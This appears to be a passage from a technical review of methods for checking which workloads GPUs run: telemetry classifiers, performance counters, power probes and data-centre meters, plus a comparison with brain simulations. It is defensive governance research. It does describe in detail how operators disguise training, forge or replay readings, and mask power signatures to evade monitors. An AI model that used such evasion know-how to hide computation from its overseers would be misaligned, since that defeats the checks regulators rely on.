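The data came from 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Rahman and Tajdari count 162 distinct workloads, although their breakdowns by category add up to about 150. Of the runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific calculations, rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs.

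The classifier labelled 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. These false alarms matter more when the forbidden work is rarer. Shortening the window to five seconds made almost no difference. Each run's windows were used only to train the classifier or only to test it, so it could not score well by recognising a run it had already seen. But it had seen other runs that used the same disguises, so 98.2% is its accuracy against known disguises.

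For undisguised work, the classifier correctly identified every new run of the workloads it had trained on. Its accuracy averaged 97.6% when Rahman and Tajdari left one workload at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on the omitted one.

Scher and Thiergart also tested the classifier on GPU models it had not been trained on. They trained it on eight models and tested it on the ninth, holding out each model in turn. It was 100% accurate on every model except the B200, for which the paper gives both 99.4% and 99.8%. The classifier did less well when trained on a single model. Accuracy stayed above 90% from one data-centre GPU to another, but often fell below 50% when the classifier was trained on a consumer GPU and tested on a data-centre one. A regulator would therefore need labelled readings from several kinds of data-centre chip, but perhaps not from every one. Scher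 and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to an operator's code could supply correctly labelled examples from the machines under inspection. The study tested only Nvidia GPUs, not chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon.

None of the workloads was a brain simulation, so these results may not all apply to emulations. The first forest separates AI from everything else, so it might well group an emulation with rendering and scientific calculations. A classifier for emulations would need labelled examples of them, and nobody has any. The general finding that nine coarse readings can distinguish broad kinds of work does still apply.

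### Disguised training

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classification against deliberate evasion, and judged it currently deployable only where the operator cooperates. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on the results, ending with 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a family, it detected that family every time.

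A real operator might invent a new disguise, so the researchers also removed each family of disguises from the training data in turn and tested the classifier on it. The table compares the results with those of an early classifier trained only on undisguised work.

| Kind of disguise | Caught by the early classifier | Caught after learning from other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
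| Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Coordinating a disguise across several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designing the disguise with access to an earlier classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The average for unfamiliar families was 95.2% without those in the last row and 92.2% with them. Five of the 20 families had a detection rate below 90%.

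The worst result, 43%, was for a light form of fine-tuning mixed with other work. This fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of numbers in an existing model. The operator in that test had studied the previous round's classifier, and some disguises like this had escaped it 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier.

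An operator may plausibly have access to the classifier. Two governments that agreed to monitor each other would probably both want to examine it, if only to dispute false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari have also released their own classifier and described its features, so a capable operator could build a similar one and practise against it. The regulator would have to keep the exact classifier secret or keep retraining it on new disguises. It is not yet clear whether retraining would help for long, since there has been only one round of this kind.

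The high detection rates for several GPUs are more encouraging, because serious training uses many GPUs. GPUs that train a model together must constantly exchange gradients or weights, and Rahman and Tajdari say the classifier learned to recognise this traffic. None of the nine readings measures the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier was presumably picking up indirect effects, such as dips in activity while GPUs waited for one another.

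No test used more than eight GPUs or more than one machine, though, and all the disguises operated at the level of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for AI programs. An operator who wrote custom kernels would have finer control over the chip's activity from moment to moment. The experiments also left out some common data-centre work, such as chatbots serving many users at once, which could trigger false alarms or help an operator hide other work.

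Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage, because disguising training wastes too much computing to be economic for the largest models. That seems right for a company racing to train such a model. But a state that wanted only a modest amount of secret training, or could wait, might accept the waste.

### More detailed counters

NVML's readings describe the GPU as a whole. GPUs also have performance counters that can record details of each kernel, such as how many operations it did and how many bytes it loaded. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to check claims about an AI model's size. The amount of arithmetic in a model's matrix multiplications depends on its dimensions and number of layers, so the counts limit which models could have produced them.

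The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks claims about a model's minimum or maximum size. It searches for a model that would violate the operator's claim but still fit the counts, and the claim passes if no such model exists. A check on the minimum size could help a cloud customer who suspects that a provider is serving a smaller model than promised. Regulators would be more interested in the maximum. The tests of the maximum include a case in which the operator breaks up a model's calculations to make it look smaller.

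According to Rahman and Tajdari, this method is 87–93% accurate, but it adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time. A one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. The delay comes from Nsight Compute, Nvidia's tool for debugging individual kernels. The method would be more practical for spot checks than for continuous monitoring. Xu and colleagues needed only two generated fragments of text for a check on minimum size. However, an operator would notice the slowdown and could behave well until the check was over.

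Other designs read detailed counters much faster. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes adding small circuits to a GPU, some to collect the counts while a kernel runs and another to compare them with a stored record of the kernel's normal behaviour. The added circuits have little effect on speed but require new chips. *Penrose* (Davies, 2025) describes a system that profiles existing GPUs at full speed, and reports a test on 32 GPUs running 154 applications. The system combines encrypted data from many users so that chip designers can study general patterns without seeing any one user's activity. A verifier examining a particular operator would need to remove that protection.

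A check on size could be useful for emulations, because a program that simulates a patch of cortex might differ from one that simulates a whole brain mainly in scale. But *Wave* relies on the regular structure of language models, and its tests used versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. The activity of simulated neurons may be far less regular, and nobody has tried the method on emulations.

### When the readings are false

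All these results assume that the readings are true, which is reasonable when a cloud provider collects them but not when the operator owns the chips. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counter readings. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, raise the risk of replay. The operator could record telemetry during a month of real inference and replay it during a month of training, and even a perfect classifier would then label the training as inference.

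Rahman and Tajdari therefore ask for three hardware guarantees:

1. The monitoring software must read the counters through a path that the operator cannot tamper with.
2. The chip must sign the readings with a key held in hardware, and include a nonce so that the operator cannot replay old ones.
3. Secure boot must protect the monitoring software itself, so that the operator cannot substitute a classifier that labels everything as inference.

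The second and third use the same tools as attestation and have the same weaknesses. The first needs more engineering, because current GPUs do not protect their counters in this way. Monfared and colleagues say that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and that regulators could adapt these counters cheaply. But Ansari considers this the weakest form of on-chip metering against a hostile operator, because the counters are accessible through firmware and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

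Monfared and colleagues try to avoid relying on trusted counters. The verifier sends the GPU puzzles at random times and measures how long the answers take. In one kind of puzzle, the GPU must find an input whose hash falls below a target. If each guess has a one in 10^10 chance of success, the search takes 10^10 guesses on average. An otherwise idle GPU that makes 10^10 guesses a second would take one second on average, while one devoting half its capacity to a hidden job would take two. A single slow answer could be bad luck, because the standard deviation of the solving time is as large as its mean. Averaging over 100 puzzles reduces the uncertainty to about a tenth of the mean, which is enough to tell one second from two.

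Monfared and colleagues also test tasks that use other parts of the GPU. One is a series of steps that must run in order, and another performs the matrix multiplications common in AI. A third computes a hash over a large block of data and can finish on time only if the data is in the GPU's memory. Storing the data there would leave less room for a hidden model. These tasks use power, and the hash puzzles in particular produce a lot of heat. The tasks can show that a GPU is busy, but not whether it is running an emulation or a weather forecast. The researchers present them as rough indicators that could supplement other checks, and do not claim they would withstand a determined adversary.

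A verifier could instead measure power with a separate instrument. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with a smart plug's readings at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. In undisguised runs, power at the wall rose by an average of 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported, so the GPU's counter was fairly accurate. Some disguises made the host processor work much harder, which added more than 100 watts at the wall but did not appear in the GPU's readings.

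### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold GPUs that recognised and slowed down one kind of work, mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned a reward by hashing one input after another until they found a result below a target. Gaming GPUs were good at this, and gamers were struggling to buy them. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced on 18 February that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about 50%. Nvidia also launched a separate line of processors for professional miners. The limiter affected only Ethereum's algorithm and similar ones, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, so some other currencies could still be mined at full speed.

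AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* said at the time that recognising the mining workload was the easy part. It predicted that the driver would be the weak point, because a single altered copy could remove the mining limiter from every RTX 3060. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reported an Nvidia spokesman's reply that the driver, the chip and its firmware used a "secure handshake" to stop anyone removing the limiter.

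Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter in some configurations by releasing a developer driver that contained internal code for removing it, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, later restored the limiter, and extended it to most of the RTX 3000 range. In May 2022, nearly 15 months after the first announcement, the mining-software company NiceHash said it had fully defeated the limiter on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).

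Classification was unusually easy in this case because every Ethereum miner had to run the same algorithm, or the network would reject the results. Miners could still change their pace. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues, who used performance counters to detect covert mining and predicted that miners might escape detection by limiting their activity, at some cost in profit. Someone training a model or running an emulation can change both the pace and the program, because either workload can be written in many ways and the operator doesn't need anyone else to accept the result.

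## Reading workloads from power draw

An operator can falsify the readings a GPU reports about itself, but the current flowing into the GPU is much harder to fake. Each operation switches transistors, which takes energy delivered through a cable. If the verifier owns a probe on that cable, the probe's readings do not pass through any hardware or software that the operator controls. To change them, the operator has to change what the GPU does, which usually slows down the forbidden work.

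Gargiulo and Kulp, and later Kimpson, recorded the current of a single GPU with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that clips around a cable and senses the magnetic field of the current inside. The coil responds only to changes in the current, so it records the pattern of activity but not the total power. It also misses the current that the GPU draws through its slot on the motherboard. Heidelberg University's *System-Level Power Profiling for AI Workloads at ESAIL* describes a test rig that also measures the slot current. The rig needs an adapter between the slot and the GPU, so someone would have to remove each GPU to fit one.

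### What access to the cable involves

According to Baker and colleagues, accurate monitoring might take one sensor for every data-centre chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but would leave larger margins of error. The sensors can be simple, though, they work with chips already in use, and the verifier can buy them from suppliers it trusts.

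Someone also has to guard the probes, because an operator could move one to an idle GPU's cable, where it would give genuine readings of the wrong chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a scheme for rival governments that relies mainly on taps on network cables but has a similar installation problem. It requires continuous monitoring of who enters the building, what equipment they touch and how the verifier's devices are wired, plus random inspections of components. Cankaya thinks tamper-evident seals help but would not rely on them alone against a government.

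Operators may also object that physical signals can carry secrets. *Kraken* (2026) describes attacks that recover a neural network's parameters from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, measured close to the chip or from further away. The work on language models is still exploratory, but an operator could reasonably fear that a dishonest verifier would try something similar with its probe.

### Recognising training from five seconds of current

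In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp tested a probe on one Nvidia H200. They made 930 recordings, each five seconds long and sampled about 10 million times a second. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with between 4 and 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, ten times each. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle.

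Their classifier is a two-stage random forest, like the one Rahman and Tajdari used for on-chip telemetry. When tested on models missing from its training data, it correctly labeled 97% of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. Most of the classifier's 30 features describe how the signal's energy is spread across frequencies, and the rest describe how the signal rises and falls over time. None of them depends on the signal's absolute strength.

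The clearest sign of training is the weight update, or optimiser update, which inference does not have. During the forward and backward passes, the arithmetic units are busy and the GPU draws a lot of current. During the update, the GPU spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so the signal becomes quieter. A larger share of the signal's energy also moves to low frequencies, and the three phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz.

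Almost all the signal's energy is below 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, the classifier still scored 95%. A verifier could therefore use a much slower probe, which would presumably reveal less about the model.

They then disguised training as inference in four ways, recording each disguise ten times on all 17 models. The detection ranges in this table are 95% intervals across the models. The loss of speed is relative to ordinary training and was measured on only four of the models.

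| Kind of disguise | Caught by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Caught after learning from the other three | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling the work | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing light fine-tuning with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

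The disguise in the last row also gave Rahman and Tajdari the most trouble. Here the update takes up only about 1% of the recording, or 50 milliseconds, and features calculated over the full five seconds barely change. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the single deepest dip:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the signal ÷ median of the signal)

The hidden fine-tuning typically had a depth of 0.68, meaning that the signal fell to about a third of its usual strength. If the depth exceeds a threshold and more than half of the dip's energy is below 10 kHz, the rule changes the label from inference to training. The frequency condition excludes dips caused by an idle GPU. With this rule, the classifier trained on the other disguises detected 98–100% of the hidden fine-tuning. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this particular disguise, and an operator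 who knew the rule could design a new one to avoid triggering it.

A 69% loss of speed makes training take more than three times as long, which may be a better deterrent, at least against training on the largest scale.

The 97% may also not carry over to another setting. All the inference consisted of processing blocks of text in one pass, as a chatbot does when it reads a prompt, and none of it involved writing an answer piece by piece. Kimpson fitted the same kind of classifier to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested it on new ones from the same GPU model. The version trained on disguises labelled every window of prompt-reading as training. The version trained without them mostly avoided that mistake but completely missed one run in which training shared the GPU with inference. Kimpson's equipment sampled and filtered the signal differently, which may explain part of the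 discrepancy, but a verifier's equipment could differ too.

### Modelling only the permitted work

A classifier needs examples of forbidden work, and it may miss disguises unlike those examples. Kimpson avoids this with one-class detection, in which a model learns only from examples of permitted work and flags anything sufficiently different. This tests whether a chip is running what the operator declared, rather than whether it is running training. To evade it, an operator has to make forbidden work look like one particular declared workload, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

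The model is an isolation forest of 500 trees. Each tree splits the permitted recordings at random values of random features until individual recordings stand alone. An unusual new recording takes fewer splits to isolate than one that resembles the permitted recordings. Kimpson used a different set of recordings of permitted work to set the threshold for counting a recording as unusual.

The data are 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The permitted work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. Once a second, the monitor checked the latest five-second window of current, and it raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive windows. On the test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference in episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes, counting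 47 in which an alarm was already on when the training began. The median delay was 3.0 seconds.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Most of that time was idling, and only about 28 minutes was inference. No alarms occurred during inference, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate there could still be as high as six an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours for each GPU, a rack of 64 would produce about 174 a day, so inspectors would need a quick way to resolve them.

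Those tests covered training that alternated with inference. In separate recordings where the two ran at the same time, the model also flagged every window, but the lowest-scoring window in one run was only just above the threshold, at 0.658 against 0.629.

All of this depends on a complete and clean reference recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out something the operator legitimately does, the monitor may raise constant false alarms. One monitor whose recording did not include idling was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. A monitor like this is useless, but the failure is obvious. If the operator runs forbidden work while the verifier is making the recording, the monitor can learn to accept that work and will then miss it without any outward sign of failure. Some mistakes in setting the threshold have the same effect.

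Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording and spread it over several sessions, since a reference made in one session flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The verifier should also run known training from time to time to confirm that the monitor still reacts. This known training has to resemble the hidden training the verifier is worried about, because a partly blinded monitor may still catch obvious training.

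An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, ordinary non-AI calculations triggered alarms almost continuously. An inspector would have to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* applies one-class detection the other way round, to readings reported by the GPU itself. The researchers fitted a model only to power readings taken while Llama models were being trained. The fitted model classed the training of Qwen models as similar, and inference and the training of an image classifier as less similar. This could help confirm an operator's statement that a chip was training a language model. There is no data yet to fit an equivalent model for emulations. Kimpson's method avoids that problem, but the operator must be able to list everything the chips will run. As with sealed software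 packages, that is hard for a research group.

### One meter for a whole data centre

A meter on a building's power supply would make a probe on every GPU unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data centre's actual power draw with what its declared chips should use, which could expose undeclared chips. Kimpson and colleagues ask in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) whether such a meter could also reveal training.

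When thousands of GPUs train one model, they all calculate at the same time and then exchange results. Power is high during the calculation and drops by around 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference across many users has no shared cycle like this. In a real training run, however, the timing of the cycle drifts because every step waits for the slowest GPU, and GPUs slow down when they overheat or their network links become congested.

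The detector uses the Viterbi algorithm, which sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers also use to follow wandering tones. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for each jump between them. Training produces a path with a high score. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training. Two readings a second were enough, provided the meter averaged over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second smooths away most of a one-second cycle.

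These results come from simulated power traces. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements of real data centres, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and had no measured traces to check it against. So the 96% figure is a prediction about real data centres, unlike the single-GPU results.

They also simulated eight kinds of disguise. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the detector. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but a day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs, while falsely flagging about one in a thousand runs that weren't training. Longer monitoring with the same test would have caught almost none of the other 13%. The disguise did not slow the GPUs, but it made learning less efficient. In a small real training experiment, training an equally good model took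 93% more computation.

Anything else with a steady rhythm near 1 Hz, including some large batches of inference, could cause false alarms. Even an A100 on its own produces a tone at around 0.4 Hz, from its power-management system.

Energy storage is a bigger difficulty because a large enough store could hide the rhythm of training from a meter at the building's edge. An operator may also have an innocent reason to install it. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes combining batteries with supercapacitors to stop swings in training power from destabilising the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier again has to install equipment close to the chips.

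### Why one power reading fits many workloads

All the methods so far try to recognise a kind of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. They start from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = r F + P₀

A chip's power draw is P = rF + P₀, where P is the power in watts, r is the energy per operation, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is the overhead, which includes leakage and cooling. Suppose a chip draws 200 watts above its overhead. It could be doing 10^14 operations a second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or twice as many at 1 picojoule each. The meter measures only P, so its reading is the same for both workloads.

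The energy per operation varies widely in practice. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a 25-fold range. Most of that range comes from the number format, because short integers need less circuitry than long floating-point numbers. But even within one 16-bit floating-point format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, almost entirely because of the values in the calculation. Multiplying by zero, for example, switches fewer transistors. The chip's voltage also affects the energy, and a power meter reveals neither the values nor the voltage.

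### How much computing can a power reading hide?

Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, and let β be the largest amount of hidden computing that the power reading cannot rule out. Kimpson and colleagues measure β as a fraction of the most computing the chip could do over the whole period in the declared number format. They assume that the declared work ran and used that format. Two limits then apply to the hidden work.

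One is energy. An honest operator's declared work might cost anything up to 2.19 picojoules per operation, so the verifier has to accept a total that high. If it actually cost 1.10, the difference is available for hidden work. At worst, the hidden operations cost only 0.51 picojoules each, the lowest figure Kimpson and colleagues measured for added work. Each declared operation then makes room for this many hidden ones:

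s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

Uncertainty about the overhead leaves more room for hidden operations. On the A100, the overhead could vary by 41.2 watts. Hidden operations running at the chip's peak rate in the declared format, 312 trillion a second, would use about 159 watts at 0.51 picojoules each. As a fraction of that peak rate, the extra room is therefore b = 41.2 ÷ 159 ≈ 0.26, and the energy limit is s h + b.

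The other limit is capacity. The declared work leaves a share 1 − h of the time free. During that time the chip can do hidden work γ times as fast as declared work, where γ is the ratio of the peak speeds of the two number formats. For 8-bit integers against 16-bit floating-point numbers on an A100, γ = 2. The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so

β(h) = min[s h + b, (1 − h) γ]

When h is small, there is plenty of free time but little declared work to explain extra energy use. When h is close to 1, there is plenty of cover but hardly any free time. The worst case is where the two limits meet:

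s h + b = (1 − h) γ, so h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ)

Substituting this h into either limit gives the peak:

β = γ (s + b) ÷ (s + γ) = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

When the declared work uses about 42% of the chip's capacity, the chip is free for the other 58% of the time. At double speed, it can do 1.16 periods' worth of operations in that time. A value above 1 means that the verifier cannot rule out more hidden operations than the chip could have done in the whole period in the declared format.

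The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound that real schedules might never reach, because it assumes the operator gets the best value of every uncertain quantity at once. To test what was achievable, Kimpson and colleagues ran an A100 with and without hidden work. They hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the energy that the verifier would have to accept. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is far too loose for a regulator who wants to detect modest amounts of undeclared computing.

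### Narrowing the bound

More information about the chip or its work reduces s, b or both. Kimpson and colleagues calculate what happens as a verifier adds one condition after another:

| Condition added | Largest β |
|---|---|
| The verifier knows the power and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work at the same clock speed and measures its energy | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a measured piece of a real language model | 0.071 |
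| The chip is warm and loaded throughout, so its overhead varies less | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work nearly eliminates the uncertainty about how much energy it uses. Kimpson and colleagues replace the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules with an allowance of 0.05 for differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's, which lowers s from 2.14 to about 0.1. But 0.05 is an assumption based on four A100s of the same model, and different hardware could vary more. The verifier must also know the operator's clock speed, because voltage changes with it. Without the clock speed, β stays close to 1. An antenna beside the rack might be able to measure it, because circuits radiate at the frequency at which they switch, but nobody has a system ready to deploy.

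The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which has no practical use. Kimpson and colleagues measured part of a real language model processing real text and found that it used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. If we assume the operator's hidden work uses that much, the same spare energy supports only a fifth as many operations. Other useful programs might use less energy per operation, however, so this does not limit hidden computing in general.

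A regulator of emulations could not justify that assumption today, because nobody has measured the energy per operation of a human emulation. Without the assumption, the other conditions reduce β only to 0.28. All these figures are specific to the A100. Kimpson and colleagues took their energy readings from the chip's own counter, and an external meter would add uncertainty from power conversion and cooling. They have not extended the bound from one chip to a data centre, where the operator could choose how to divide the declared work among chips.

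### Kind and amount

Identifying the type of workload depends on the shape of the signal over time. Gargiulo and Kulp's features ignore the signal's absolute strength, and their rule for detecting hidden fine-tuning can rely on a single dip lasting a fraction of a second. Such a dip is evidence of a weight update, but it doesn't reliably show how much training was done. The bound β uses only the total energy over the whole period. It gives an upper limit on how many operations the chip could have done, whatever they were for.

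Estimating how much computation a workload performs can depend on knowing what kind of workload it is. *flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes an attempt to estimate the number of operations in a training run on two V100 GPUs. The verifier could not see the code but had readings of power, memory use and traffic between the GPUs. The estimates relied on calibration against sample training runs, so the verifier had to know beforehand that the workload was training. An operator who disguised the kind of work could therefore make the estimate inaccurate.

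Cankaya doubts that knowing the share of computing spent on training, or the total number of operations, would be enough for a treaty between rivals, because neither would reveal much about which models an operator ran or for what purpose. The amount of computing still matters for enforcing a rule against copying. An unauthorised second copy of a permitted emulation is the same kind of work as the first, so the verifier would have to notice the extra computing. If the A100 figure of 0.28 applied to an entire data centre, 36,000 accelerators busy with declared work could hide up to about 10,000 accelerators' worth of computing. That is roughly what Zanichelli and colleagues estimate one human emulation would need.

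## Whether an emulation would stand out from other computation

There are no recordings of a human emulation to train a classifier on. The closest existing programs are the brain simulations that neuroscientists run on supercomputers, which give some idea of what an emulation would look like from outside the machine.

### One step of a simulated brain

A brain simulation stores a few numbers for each neuron and synapse and advances them in small, fixed steps of time. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest, the main number is the voltage u across the neuron's membrane. At each step, the voltage drifts back towards its resting value and changes with the input from other neurons:

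u(t + Δt) = u_rest + (u(t) − u_rest) e^(−Δt/τ) + input

Δt is the length of the step, and τ sets how fast the voltage u leaks back toward rest. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds and a τ of 10 milliseconds, the voltage leaks about 1% of the way back to rest at each step. When u crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and u resets.

*Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) describes how NEST, a widely used simulator, repeats this for a whole network. NEST updates every neuron in steps of typically 0.1 milliseconds. The computers sharing the work then exchange data on which neurons fired. Because spikes take time to travel along a nerve fibre, the computers need to exchange this data only once per interval equal to the shortest delay in the network. In the benchmark, that delay was 1.5 milliseconds, or 15 updates. Finally, each computer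 looks up the synapses of every neuron that fired and adds their strengths to the inputs of the target neurons.

These look-ups are often the slowest part. Each neuron has thousands of synapses, and their targets are scattered across the computer's memory, so the order of access is practically random. Each item fetched also needs very little arithmetic. If a synapse's record is 12 bytes and needs one addition, the arithmetic intensity is less than 0.1 operations per byte, compared with about one for a chatbot writing an answer for one user.

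More realistic neuron models increase the share of computation done inside each neuron. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, while a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which tracks the opening and closing of channels in the membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Dividing each neuron into compartments to represent its branches multiplies the number of operations again. A chip can do this extra arithmetic in an orderly way.

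### Limits set by memory

The main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammal-sized brains are memory and the links between chips (Zanichelli, Schons et al., *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). As a rough example, an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory once. If that memory were filled with synapse data and the program updated every synapse each 0.1 milliseconds, the simulation would run about 240 times slower than a living brain, however fast the chip's arithmetic was.

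An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire once a second on average, only one synapse in 10,000 is active during any 0.1-millisecond step. The chip then reads about 8 megabytes per step, which takes 2.4 microseconds if the data are in order and much longer if they are scattered. Emulating the same brain could therefore keep a chip's memory fully busy or leave it idle most of the time, depending on how the programmer handled the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven methods to reduce computation by several orders of magnitude, but by less in dense networks with high firing rates.

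### A mouse cortex and a human-sized network

In November 2025, the Allen Institute announced that it and Japanese colleagues had simulated an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model has nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Each neuron consists of hundreds of compartments, according to GeekWire, and the full-scale run took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections. It leaves out about 60 million neurons in the rest of the mouse brain, and its synapses do not change through learning. It is not a whole-brain emulation by the definition Zanichelli and colleagues use.

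Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated a network the size of a human brain, with much simpler neurons. It had 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to set how many neurons each region received and how likely regions were to connect, but the program drew the individual synapses at random, so the network isn't a copy of any particular person's brain.

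Both runs used only a small fraction of the hardware's arithmetic capacity. The human-sized network sustained 24.4 × 10^15 operations a second, about 1% of the theoretical peak of its nodes. Feng and colleagues report that the mouse cortex simulation ran on 145,728 Fugaku nodes and performed an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 operations a second. That is about 2% of what those nodes could do on the benchmark used to rank supercomputers.

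But the two runs probably spent that effort differently. Each Fugaku node had only about 60 neurons, so much of its work would have been the arithmetic of simulating the inside of each neuron. The simulator, Neulite, speeds up this arithmetic with instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once. Each LineShine node had nearly five million neurons and more than five billion synapses, and memory speed limited how fast it could deliver spikes. The spike messages averaged 357 bytes, but network links reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes.

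The speed of brain simulations relative to real time has varied widely. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a simulation of 1.86 billion neurons on Japan's K computer that took 2,482 seconds for each simulated second. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a later human-scale model on 14,012 GPUs that ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired.

### Comparison with AI and scientific computing

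In this table, "measured" means somebody recorded the property on a running system, and "inferred" means the property follows from how such programs usually work.

| | Brain simulation | Language-model inference | Scientific simulation, such as weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Many small equations, plus an addition for each synapse a spike reaches (inferred); 1–2% of available arithmetic used (measured) | Dense matrix multiplication (inferred); reading a prompt can be as arithmetic-heavy as training (measured) | High-precision calculations on grids or particles (inferred) |
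| Memory traffic | Scattered look-ups, often the main limit on speed (measured) | Memory speed limits the writing of answers (measured); reads are long and orderly (inferred) | Mostly orderly passes over neighbouring data (inferred) |
| Communication | Huge numbers of small messages, averaging 357 bytes (measured) | Larger, regular transfers between chips sharing a model (inferred) | Regular transfers, often between neighbours (inferred) |
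| Response to user requests | Usually none; an emulation might receive constant sensory input (inferred) | Rises and falls with demand (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| Length of run | Under an hour for the core of the human-sized test (measured); perhaps years for an emulation (inferred) | Seconds per answer, months for the service (inferred) | Hours to weeks (inferred) |

The measurements for language models come from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The brain simulations ran on supercomputers with ordinary processors, and a simulation on GPUs could look different.

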